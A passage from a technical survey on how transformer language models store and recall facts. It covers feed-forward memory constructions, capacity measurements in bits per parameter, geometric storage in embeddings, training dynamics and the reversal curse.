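Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. This is a gated layer of the three-matrix kind common in newer models. $G$, $A$ and $E$ form the encoder, which produces the code, and $B$ is the decoder, which expands the code to length $d$. Since $B$ and $E$ are both linear, they can be merged into one output matrix.

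To see how the encoder works in a simple case, suppose every input has the form $e_i - e_j$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. If $G$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma$ is ReLU, the gate $\sigma(Gx)$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else, so only row $i$ of $A$ affects the output. That row gives $A_{ii} - A_{ij}$, and we can set these entries to produce any number. If $i$ stands for the subject and $j$ for the relation, $A$ is a lookup table with one row per subject and one column per relation.

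For more general inputs, Dugan and colleagues choose $G$ at random. Once $G$ is fixed, the output depends linearly on $A$, so each fact gives one linear equation. These equations almost always have a solution if $A$ has at least as many entries as there are facts. Each number in the code therefore requires about $2F$ weights, half in $G$ and half in $A$.

The length of the code depends on the decoder, which is a random matrix. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on random projections, about $\log F$ random dimensions preserve dot products well enough for the right answer to keep the highest score. Multiplying this length by $2F$ gives a total on the order of $F \log F$, which matches the minimum up to a constant factor. The code has to be longer if the answers' vectors are hard to tell apart. A measure of this difficulty, called decodability, predicted the required size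 of both constructed and trained layers with an $R^2$ above 0.97.

The constructed layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than those of Nichani and colleagues. Layers trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer than the constructed layers. The encoder–decoder design thus accounts for how layer size grows with the number of facts, but trained layers are much more efficient and may work differently.

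### Swapping the layer to swap the facts

A transformer containing such a layer might still memorise the facts in its attention weights. To test for this, Dugan and colleagues froze a fact-storing layer inside a one-layer transformer and trained the rest to find a key token among junk tokens and output its value. They then replaced the layer with one that stored different facts, without further training. They call the transformer's accuracy on the new facts its fact-adaptive accuracy, which would be low if the transformer had memorised the old facts outside the layer.

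In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues achieved over 99% accuracy, but only after changing the transformer's architecture. They removed the residual connections so that information could not bypass the feed-forward layer, and fixed attention's value and output matrices to the identity so that attention could not store facts. They also tied the transformer's embeddings to the layer's and froze the normalisation before it, to keep inputs in the form the layer required. A standard transformer has none of these restrictions, so the result shows that attention can work with a separate fact store, but it does not show that ordinary training keeps the two separate.

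Spreading out the answer vectors let a layer store more facts. But it also made the layer's output more sensitive to small changes in the input, and transformers then had more trouble learning to use the layer.

In another experiment, Dugan and colleagues used the one-layer transformer as a small language model for sentences about books and their authors. When they replaced its feed-forward layer with one that stored new facts, the model gave those facts with over 99% accuracy, while its loss on other tokens rose by about 3%. In this model, at least, the feed-forward layer held the facts and the rest of the network handled the language around them.

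### How many bits a parameter holds

The constructions show how storage can scale with size, but how much a trained transformer actually stores has to be measured. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated up to 20 million fictional people with random names, birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. They turned these into short biographies and trained GPT-2-style models on them from scratch. From each model's loss on the names and attributes, ignoring the wording of the sentences, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. An attribute counts in full if the model predicts it with certainty, and not at all if the model is guessing at random.

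Models of different depths and widths stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Models that had to store up to 1.8 bits per parameter learned almost everything. At 47.6 bits for attributes and 4 bits for the name, facts about 10 million people total about 516 million bits, so about 290 million parameters would be enough to store them.

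These figures apply to whole transformers. Allen-Zhu and Li also removed all the feed-forward layers, and after 1,000 presentations the attention layers still stored about 2 bits per parameter. After only 100 presentations, removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Feed-forward layers therefore seem to help models learn facts from fewer presentations, but attention layers can also store facts.

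In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small GPT-2-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits and is independent of the others, so any improvement over guessing must come from memory. As the dataset grew, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at a maximum, which they took as the model's capacity.

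Morris and colleagues count every token of a string that the model only has to continue in order. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, though the model must also learn the sentences around them and find each attribute from the person's name. Neither group tested how much of the gap between their figures comes from this difference. Their figures also aren't directly comparable with the 0.72 bits per weight of an optimal linear matrix, because that calculation leaves out the embeddings, which a transformer has to learn and store.

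Numerical precision affects capacity less than one might expect. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li could round trained weights to 8 bits with almost no loss of capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Models use this capacity less efficiently when trained on ordinary data. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the amount of useful knowledge stored after 100 presentations fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token in front of the useful text reduced this drop to a factor of 2.

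### Recall depends on model size and topic frequency

Nobody can count the stored bits this way in models trained on real text, but researchers can measure how many questions a model answers correctly. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count ($R^2 = 0.91$). For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token, as we would expect if the limit is storage. Newer models were no better at recall than older ones of the same size.

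Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, added the frequency of the topic. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models that use all their weights on every token, they fitted

$$\text{quality} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} n - 5.19$$

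Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $n$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often it occurs in the training data. The curve is a sigmoid: it is flat near 0, rises through the middle and flattens out near 1. The formula predicts these scores:

| Parameters | Topic with 100 works | Topic with 100,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.46 |
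| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.72 |

A topic that is ten times rarer requires about twice as many parameters for the same score. The sigmoid is also compatible with Li's straight line, because the average of several tiers whose sigmoids rise at different model sizes is nearly straight over a wide range.

Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of superposition. They propose that frequent facts leave a stronger signal in the weights, larger models have less interference, and recall succeeds when the signal is stronger than the interference. The same comparison determines which associations survive in a single matrix when some are stored more strongly than others. Smith and colleagues use this explanation to motivate the formula, not to derive it, and the data would fit other explanations too. Size and frequency account for 60% of the variation in scores, which can differ by as much as 0.23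 between models of equal size. The study covers only references and did not control what the models were trained on.

The references that models got right fit this account. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled work that was less prominent. The smallest models often repeated a familiar title. Of nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B, eight were to the same 1971 book, with different publication years.

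## Storing facts in the geometry of the embeddings

In the constructions so far, a subject's vector is an arbitrary label. The vector for France only identifies the country, and the facts about it are all in the weights that process the vector. But transformers learn their embeddings along with their other weights, so training could also put facts into the vectors. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) work out how this could happen. In their account, a subject's vector is a sum of components, one per relation, and each component encodes the subject's attribute for that relation. The feed-forward layer only selects the component for the relation in the prompt, so it doesn't need to store any facts.

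### Selecting one of two attributes

The four facts about Ana and Ben, which no linear map can store, are enough to show how selection works. Give each city a code of two numbers, (1, 1) for Paris and (1, −1) for Rome. Each person's vector contains two such codes, first the birthplace and then the workplace, followed by a zero:

$$\text{Ana} = (1, 1,\; 1, -1,\; 0) \qquad \text{Ben} = (1, -1,\; 1, 1,\; 0)$$

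The relation vectors are zero except for the last number, which is 1 for "born in" and 2 for "works in". Attention adds the subject and the relation, so for "Ana + born in" the feed-forward layer receives (1, 1, 1, −1, 1). It then does the following:

1. It uses the last number, $z$, to compute a penalty for each block. The penalty is $2|z-1|$ for the birthplace block and $2|z-2|$ for the workplace block, so "born in" gives penalties of 0 and 2. (ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.)
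2. It replaces every entry $v$ of a block with penalty $p$ by $\mathrm{ReLU}(v-p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-v-p)$. If $p = 0$, this equals $v$. If $p = 2$, both terms are zero, because $v$ is either 1 or −1.
3. It adds the two blocks.

| Input | Birthplace block after step 2 | Workplace block after step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana + born in | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) = Paris |
| Ana + works in | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) = Rome |
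| Ben + born in | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) = Rome |
| Ben + works in | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) = Paris |

The weights of this layer contain nothing about Ana, Ben or the two cities. To change Ana's birthplace to Rome, we would change the second number in her vector without changing the layer. We could also add a third person without adding neurons, since that person would only need a new vector.

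### The width this requires

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the same design works for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. In their task, a single pool of $N$ entities supplies both the subjects and the attributes, and each relation is a bijection: it pairs every subject with a different attribute and uses every attribute once. All relations therefore share the same possible answers, which Nichani and colleagues had ruled out. A one-layer transformer can recall all $NR$ facts with an embedding dimension of

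$$d = 6R \log_2 N + 1$$

and a number of neurons on the order of $R \log N$.

The $6 \log_2 N$ is the length of one attribute's code. Only $\log_2 N$ binary digits are needed to give each attribute a different code, but the extra length keeps the codes well separated. If we draw codes of +1s and −1s at random, there is a positive chance that no two different codes have a dot product above $4.5 \log_2 N$, so a set of codes with this property exists. With such a set, the right attribute always gets the highest score, because a code's dot product with itself is $6 \log_2 N$. The vector needs $R$ of these blocks and one more number for the relation. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, each code has 72 entries and the width is 1,153. Doubling the number of subjects adds only six entries to each block.

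Attention can also select the matching block. In a variant without a feed-forward layer, each relation has its own attention head, which attends to the subject only if the prompt contains that relation and then copies out the block.

None of this reduces the total number of parameters. The embedding table has one row of length $d$ per subject, so it contains about $6NR \log_2 N$ numbers, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total is similar to that of a lookup design. The facts have moved from the feed-forward weights into the table. This saves computation, because the model reads only one row of the table per token but multiplies by every weight in a feed-forward layer. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in a practical architecture by adding tables of vectors for short token sequences at certain layers of a language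 model. They find that this relieves the early layers of reconstructing fixed knowledge.

### Trained and frozen embeddings

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether gradient descent finds them, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 entities and between 2 and 16 relations, with each relation a random bijection. As a control, they repeated the runs with the entities' input embeddings frozen at their random starting values, so the model had to store the facts in its other weights.

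With trained embeddings, a width of 128 was enough for perfect recall at every number of relations, whereas frozen embeddings required a width of 512 for 16 relations. The trained models needed far fewer than the 1,153 dimensions used in the proof, so they must pack the attributes more tightly than separate blocks of +1s and −1s would.

The size of the feed-forward layer also suggests that the facts are mostly elsewhere. At width 128 it has about 131,000 weights, while 16 random bijections of 4,096 entities contain about 690,000 bits. Storing them all in that layer would take more than 5 bits per weight, compared with the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in trained transformers. (Some of the facts could be in the unembedding, which is a separate table in these models and stays trainable in the control.)

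The group also searched for the smallest width $d$ that gave 95% accuracy with eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 entities. With trained embeddings, this width grew with the logarithm of $N$, as the theorem predicts. With frozen embeddings, it grew in proportion to $N$ when the layer had 64 neurons, and to about $\sqrt{N}$ when it had $4d$ neurons. The exponents differ because the number of feed-forward weights is proportional to $d$ in the first case and to $d^2$ in the second. In both cases, the number of weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

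If the embeddings contain the facts, a linear readout should be able to recover them. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map from the subjects' input embeddings to their attributes' vectors, then tested it on subjects whose facts the model had learned but which were left out of the fit. Because the facts are random, the readout can succeed on a new subject only if that subject's own vector contains the answer. The readout was almost perfect wherever the model had enough capacity. With frozen embeddings it was at chance, because random vectors contain no facts.

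Two interventions tested whether the model uses this information. First, the group inverted the readout for one relation to find the smallest change to a subject's vector that would swap in a different attribute. They scored each edit on whether the model gave the new answer for that relation and whether it kept its answers for the other relations. Models with enough capacity scored high on the two combined. The edits were cleanest when they used only the strongest directions of the readout, because the weak ones added noise.

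In the second intervention, they froze a trained model and drew new random facts for every relation. They then used the old readouts to calculate the vector each subject would need to encode its new attributes, and put these vectors into the embedding table. Without further training, the model answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly. The same procedure gave almost chance accuracy in models with frozen embeddings. Dugan and colleagues had changed a transformer's facts by replacing the feed-forward layer and keeping everything else. This intervention instead kept the layer and changed the subject vectors, which is strong evidence that in these models the layer selects attributes and does not store them.

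### Errors when the vectors are too short

If the width is too small, the components for different relations must overlap, and the layer cannot separate them cleanly. The geometric account therefore predicts that the model will mistakenly give one of the subject's other attributes, such as Ana's workplace when the prompt asks for her birthplace.

Ravfogel and colleagues classified the errors of models with 16 relations that were too narrow to store everything, and compared trained and frozen embeddings at similar accuracy:

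| Embeddings | Width | Accuracy | Errors that give the subject's attribute for another relation | Median rank of the right answer, on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 24 | 0.06 | 78% | 36 |
| Frozen | 128 | 0.07 | 10% | 124 |
| Trained | 48 | 0.59 | 84% | 3 |
| Frozen | 256 | 0.55 | 39% | 7 |

Random wrong answers would fall into this category 0.37% of the time. At width 48, the trained model split most of its probability almost evenly between the correct attribute (36% on average) and the subject's 15 other attributes combined (34%).

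The frozen models also made this mistake far more often than chance, as expected, because facts about the same subject overlap in a lookup layer too, which raises the scores of Ana's other attributes. Facts with the same relation also overlap, but they raise all the scores about equally because each attribute belongs to exactly one subject. Both kinds of storage therefore produce errors where the model confuses relations, and only the frequency of these errors distinguishes them. Whether large language models make this kind of error for the same reason is untested.

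### Chains of relations

Some questions chain relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of $x$?" In the geometric account, the vector for $x$ encodes who his wife is, and the vector for his wife encodes who her mother is. But a transformer can look up a token's embedding only if that token is in its input. If the wife's name isn't in the input, the model can't look up her vector, even after it has computed who she is.

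Ravfogel and colleagues give two ways of answering such questions without generating intermediate text. Both use one transformer layer per step. In the first, the vector for $x$ contains the answer to every possible chain. For $R$ relations and $k$ steps there are $R^k$ chains, so the width has to be on the order of $R^k \log N$. With 16 relations and four steps, each subject's vector would have to contain 65,536 answers. In the second, the vectors are short labels and every feed-forward layer contains a lookup table of all the facts, which takes on the order of $NR$ neurons.

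The model can avoid both requirements by writing out the intermediate answers. Once it writes the wife's name, the name becomes an input token, and the model retrieves her vector with all her attributes. Each step is then a one-relation question. A single layer with a width on the order of $R \log N + k$ and about $R \log N$ neurons is enough for any number of steps.

They also prove a lower bound for models that don't write out the steps. The proof compares the number of different sets of answers the task allows with the number of bits in the weights and embeddings. The bound confirms that short vectors require large weights, but it leaves a gap for vectors of intermediate length. The part involving $R^k$ applies only if there are at least $2R^{2k}$ subjects, which is 200 million for ten relations and four steps. With fewer subjects, the proof does not rule out a smaller model.

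In experiments with 2,048 entities and a width of 256, models were almost perfect when they had trained embeddings and wrote out the steps, even for chains of four relations drawn from 16. Models that had to answer directly did much worse with longer chains and more relations. But these models had only one layer, while both designs for direct answers use one layer per step, so the lack of depth may explain some of the drop. With frozen embeddings, accuracy collapsed in nearly every setting, even when the models wrote out the steps.

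### Geometry from isolated associations

A different experiment found structured embeddings in models that had no obvious reason to learn them. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models to memorise the edges of a graph, with one token for each node. If $e_u$ is the vector of node $u$, the two kinds of storage in their simplest form score a possible neighbour $v$ as

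$$e_u^\top W e_v \;\text{ (lookup)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad e_u \cdot e_v \;\text{ (geometric)}$$

The lookup form is a linear associative memory. The geometric form has no $W$, so the vectors of connected nodes must themselves be close together. As a result, nodes several steps apart but in the same part of the graph also end up near each other, although they never occur together in the training data.

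The main test used a graph in which many separate paths of equal length branch out from a central node. The models memorised all the edges in both directions. For 75% of the paths, they also learned to name the first node when given the last. For the remaining paths, they had seen the individual edges but never the two ends together. With a lookup, a model would have to follow the edges back one at a time inside the network, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the time needed to learn this should grow exponentially with the length of the path. Yet transformers reached up to 100% accuracy on these remaining paths, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They could do this because nodes on the same path had similar embeddings, so the model only had to compare the paths' first nodes and pick the one whose embedding best matched the last node's.

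This doesn't contradict the theorem on chained relations. Following a path back uses the same relation at every step, so each end node has one answer rather than a branching set of $R^k$ answers to store. Surprisingly, the model learns the answer for paths it has never seen as a whole.

The same clustering appeared when the models trained only on single edges, with no questions about paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues rule out several simple explanations for the clustering. The models had enough capacity for a lookup, and on small graphs they could learn one if their embeddings were frozen. A lookup was also faster to learn, taking 2 training steps on a small graph compared with about 100 for the geometry. The geometry is not more compact either, since both forms need about the same number of bits for such sparse graphs.

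To find out where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a model consisting only of an embedding table, which also serves as its unembedding. Its vectors converged on the leading eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every node, and the leading ones change gradually along the edges, so they place whole regions of the graph close together. This happened even when the vectors were long enough to need no compression. However, the simple model cannot store a lookup, so it doesn't explain why a transformer that can store one moves towards geometry anyway. Transformers also had less orderly embeddings than the simple model, and the researchers conjecture that transformers mix lookup and geometric storage.

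### Lookup in early layers, selection later

In a large language model, the embedding table cannot contain most facts about people, because different names share tokens. Miles Davis, Angela Davis and everyone else with that surname share the embedding for "Davis". Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on sentences about 4,610 real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. When the tokenizer split names into words, a linear readout from the input embeddings found the right answer for 71% of new subjects. In a similar run where every entity had its own token, the figure was over 97%.

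So a deep model has to combine the tokens of a name before any single vector can contain that person's attributes. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) suggests that early and middle layers look up the subject's attributes and add them to its hidden state, a process known as enrichment, and that the geometric account describes this enriched state, from which the relation selects one attribute. Consistent with this, Ravfogel and colleagues found that attributes are easier to read from the later layers of pretrained models than from their input embeddings.

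If this is right, most of the facts are in the weights of the early layers, and storing them takes about as many parameters as a lookup requires. The formula $R \log N$ would then describe how wide a hidden state must be to hold one subject's attributes, but would be little help in estimating how many facts the whole model can store.

The accounts are also harder to tell apart in a deep model. In a one-layer model, a readout from the subject's input embedding succeeds only if training put the facts into the embedding table. In a deep model, a readout from a middle layer would also succeed if earlier layers had looked the attributes up, so its success doesn't show which weights store them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues list how to separate the two kinds of storage in a deep network as an unsolved problem.

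The interventions that support selection were all done on one-layer models with random facts. Real facts differ in frequency and are correlated. A person's birthplace often predicts their native language, for example, so a vector that encoded every attribute independently would waste space. The experiments also represent each relation as a single token with a fixed meaning, which the layer can use directly to select an attribute. In ordinary text, a model first has to recognise that "was born in" and "is a native of" refer to the same attribute.

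## How training writes associations into the weights

A language model learns to store associations through gradient descent, without a storage rule chosen in advance. Each small step changes the weights to make the next token of the training text slightly more probable. For a weight matrix, this step is an outer product, much like one term of the Hebbian rule.

### One gradient step

Take a matrix $W$ that maps the vector $e_i$ of an input token to scores $u_k \cdot W e_i$ for the possible next tokens, and keep all the vectors fixed. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\hat p_k$. Suppose the text continues with token $y$. The usual loss is $-\log \hat p_y$, and a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the matrix by

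$$\Delta W = \eta\,\Big(u_y - \sum_k \hat p_k\, u_k\Big)\, e_i^\top$$

The bracket is the prediction error, written as a sum of output vectors. Suppose an untrained model gives four candidate cities a probability of 0.25 each. The example "France → Paris" then adds 0.75 times the vector for Paris and subtracts 0.25 times each of the other three, all paired with the vector for France. Once Paris has a probability of 0.9, the same example adds only 0.1 times the Paris vector. Gradient descent therefore changes the weights most for associations the model still gets wrong, whereas the Hebbian rule adds the same amount every time.

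*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) derives this gradient averaged over a whole dataset. Each step adds a weighted sum of outer products $u_j e_i^\top$, so the trained matrix equals its starting value plus a sum of the same form. With fixed vectors, the loss is convex in $W$, so gradient descent with suitable step sizes gets close to the best possible matrix.

Matrices deeper in the network follow the same pattern. If a matrix receives the input $x$, and $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to its output, the step is $-\eta\, g\, x^\top$. *VisionHOPE* (2026), a paper on image models, describes the input as the write address and $-g$ as the write signal. In a deep layer, $g$ is the prediction error after it has passed back through the later layers, so what a step writes depends on what those layers already do. If they don't yet pass the error back to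 the right position, the step writes nothing useful there.

Bietti and colleagues observed a similar order of learning in a simplified two-layer transformer. They generated text with the character-pair frequencies of Shakespeare, except that in each sequence a few trigger characters were always followed by a character chosen for that sequence. The model can store the ordinary pairs in its weights, but it has to copy the special ones from earlier in the sequence. It learned the ordinary pairs before it developed the induction head that does the copying. Within the induction head, the matrix that produces the output formed before the matrices that direct attention.

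### Three tables of word statistics

Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings and several matrices. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, instead train all the weights of an attention-only transformer together, on natural text. Each token has its own coordinate in their model, so every matrix has one row and one column per vocabulary entry and can be read as a table. They prove that if the weights start close to zero, simple statistics of the text determine them early in training. There are three such statistics:

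- The bigram table $B$ records how often token $j$ directly follows token $i$. Its entries are $B_{ij} = P(i)\,\big(P(j \mid i) - 1/V\big)$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Averaging the gradient step above over the text, with every $\hat p_k$ still at $1/V$, gives this same table.
- The interchangeability table $B^\top B$ has a high entry for two tokens that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy" and "sad".
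- The context table $\Phi$ records how often token $j$ occurs anywhere earlier in a text before token $i$, relative to an average.

The transformer's matrices combine them as follows:

| Matrix | Early form | First step at which it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $B$ | 1 |
| Value | $\Phi^\top B^\top$ | 2 |
| Attention (key–query) | built from $B^\top B$ and $\Phi$ | 3 |

The value matrix forms after the output matrix because the error signal reaches it only through the output matrix, which starts near zero. The attention matrix forms last because it depends on both. All layers start with the same forms and differentiate later.

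An example with invented numbers shows how the tables work together. Suppose "small" precedes "fish" and "frog" with strength 2 each, and "big" precedes "fish" with strength 1 and "truck" with strength 2. "Pond" often occurs earlier in texts about fish, with strength 1, but never in texts about frogs or trucks. The prompt is "At the pond, Tim saw a big", and attention at the last position selects "pond".

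The output matrix maps "big" directly to its usual successors, so "truck" scores 2 and "fish" scores 1. Meanwhile, the value matrix maps "pond" first to "fish" (through $\Phi^\top$) and then to the words that precede "fish" (through $B^\top$), which gives "small" with strength 2 and "big" with strength 1. The output matrix then maps these two words to their successors:

| Source of the score | fish | frog | truck |
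|---|---|---|---|
| "big", directly | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "pond", through attention | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 4 |

"Fish" wins because of the pond. "Frog" also gains, although it never occurred with "pond", because it follows some of the same words as "fish". (The example leaves out the terms that centre the tables, and gives attention far more influence than it has early in training, when its contribution barely changes the output.)

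The entries of the attention matrix come from the same scores. At each position in the training text, the gradient scores every earlier token against the word that actually came next, using the path just described from "pond" to "fish". It adds the result to the entry for that earlier token and the current one. If "fish" often follows "big" in texts that mention a pond, "big" comes to attend to "pond".

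### How long the tables last

Im and colleagues tested the theorem on a three-layer attention-only model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned matrices stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs. At ten times that rate, it was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. The associations in the tables also made sense, with "pond", "lake", "water" and "boat" among the context words most strongly tied to "fish".

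By the end of the faster run, the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. A loss of 8.00 is equivalent to guessing evenly among 3,000 words, and 5.35 to guessing evenly among about 210. So the weights had already moved noticeably away from the tables while the model was still far from fluent.

Im and colleagues ran a more realistic but less direct test on Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with published training checkpoints. It has feed-forward layers, and its hidden states are much shorter than its vocabulary, so its weights cannot be read as tables. They fed it each vocabulary token on its own and computed how similar the resulting states were to one another. They then compared this pattern with the one their tables predict, and made a similar comparison for attention. The agreement was very strong early in training, except for attention in the first layer. It weakened later, starting in the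 earlier layers. Quite different matrices can produce the same pattern of similarities, so the test supports the theory's account of which tokens the model groups together more than its account of what each matrix contains.

It is reasonable to read weights as co-occurrence tables near the start of training, but not in a finished model. Such a table has only one number per pair of tokens, so "France" raises the score of "Paris" by the same amount whether the prompt asks for the capital or the currency. The model takes longer to learn which object belongs to a particular subject and relation.

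### Plausible answers before correct ones

Partway through training, a model can give the right kind of object for a relation but can't yet match it to the subject. When asked where someone was born, for example, it names a common birthplace. Nichani and colleagues found this stage in a simplified attention model trained on their factual recall task. When there were many more subjects than relations, gradient descent learned the relations' associations before the subjects'. Each relation occurs in many more training examples than each subject does, so its associations receive larger updates.

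Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed the same stage in an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters, trained on biographies of fictional people. They tested the model on each person with sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating whole sentences. The model quickly learned how common each attribute, such as a birthplace or employer, was in the population. Its loss then stayed almost constant, at the level an ideal model would reach from these frequencies alone. The model began to learn which attributes belonged to which person only after this plateau, whose length was nearly proportional to the number of people.

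One explanation for the plateau is that the model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. But Zucchet and colleagues found that attention matters too. They saved a model's attention patterns at various points in training, then trained new models with these patterns imposed. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau, which would be hard to explain if too few repetitions were the only obstacle. Patterns from the beginning of training were worse than untrained ones, because they put most of the attention on the words that indicate the type of attribute and too little on the name.

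The form of the gradient step explains why this slows learning. The error arises where the model predicts the attribute, but the weights that look up a person act at the position of the name, and only attention can carry the error between the two positions. Until attention at the answer position focuses on the name, the error spreads over irrelevant tokens, and little of it reaches the name's position, where it can train the weights to store the fact.

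Uneven data shortens the plateau. If some people appear much more often than others, the model develops the necessary attention patterns on them and can then use those patterns for everyone else. However, it learns the rare people more slowly. Zucchet and colleagues therefore got the best results by changing the distribution during training. They also found that as soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it became overconfident about people it had never seen. Later training on new people quickly damaged the associations already stored in the feed-forward layers.

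A model trained on ordinary text shows a similar order. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open model, on 160 facts from ten relations. The model first reached 80% accuracy on relations such as a country's capital after about 104 billion tokens, but took about 293 billion for relations whose answer is a person's name, such as a film's director. By then, the right name was usually among the model's top ten candidates, so the remaining step was to rank it first.

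Hakimi and colleagues also traced which attention heads contributed to the answers. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Most of the early heads contributed to all kinds of tokens, while heads specific to one relation or one fact became common later. The heads specific to single facts changed the most. The set at the last of the 40 checkpoints overlapped by only 0.2 with the set in the final model, but more than two thirds of the training took place between those two points, so this doesn't show rapid change. Feed-forward layers looked steadier, but the study treated each layer as one unit, and a unit made of thousands of neurons will almost always seem general-purpose.

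### Effects of the optimizer and the width

How long the model keeps giving plausible answers also depends on the training algorithm. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) study the task of Nichani and colleagues, with $S$ subjects and $R$ relations. They prove that under plain gradient descent, the model takes about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long to learn the subject's contribution as the relation's. This factor is 2 with 64 subjects and 16 relations, and about 100 with a million subjects and 100 relations.

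Muon, an optimizer that several groups have used for large language models, makes the factor roughly constant. It decomposes each update of a matrix into directions with different strengths, $U \Sigma V^\top$, and replaces it with $UV^\top$, which gives every direction the same strength. Frequent associations then no longer dominate the update. For Adam, the older standard optimizer, the outcome depends on the token vectors. Some choices give a long delay, some give none, and some reverse the order. These proofs cover idealised versions of the optimizers, a single attention layer and token vectors at exact right angles, but they show that storing facts does not require learning the relation first.

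Assuming that token vectors are exactly orthogonal also hides a problem with packing many facts into few dimensions. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer model with random token vectors that has to find one marked token in a sequence and return its partner. The other tokens' vectors overlap with the marked token's vector by chance, which adds noise to the gradient. Wider vectors and more training examples both reduce the noise, and their effects multiply.

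For short sequences, a model can be nearly as small as storage allows and still learn from roughly the minimum number of examples. For long sequences, it needs either more width or more data. The proof covers only three gradient steps, but Vural and colleagues found similar scaling when they trained the models normally. Even when associations fit within the capacity limits for a single matrix, a model may therefore need extra width or data to learn them.

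### The reversal curse

Training on "France → Paris" adds the term $u_{\text{Paris}}\, e_{\text{France}}^\top$ to the weights. For a question in the other direction, the input is $e_{\text{Paris}}$ and the correct output is $u_{\text{France}}$. The stored term contributes almost nothing, because $e_{\text{France}} \cdot e_{\text{Paris}}$ is close to zero, and that small contribution points towards Paris. Answering correctly would require a separate term, $u_{\text{France}}\, e_{\text{Paris}}^\top$, which training on "France → Paris" doesn't add.

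Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that language models fail in just this way. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each, and then asked about them in both directions. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
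|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and including other facts in both orders in training did not help. Yet models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the failure lies in what training stored, not in the ability to draw the inference.

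Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name a parent of real celebrities, which it did correctly 79% of the time. When given the parent instead, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data, and the reverse test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly.

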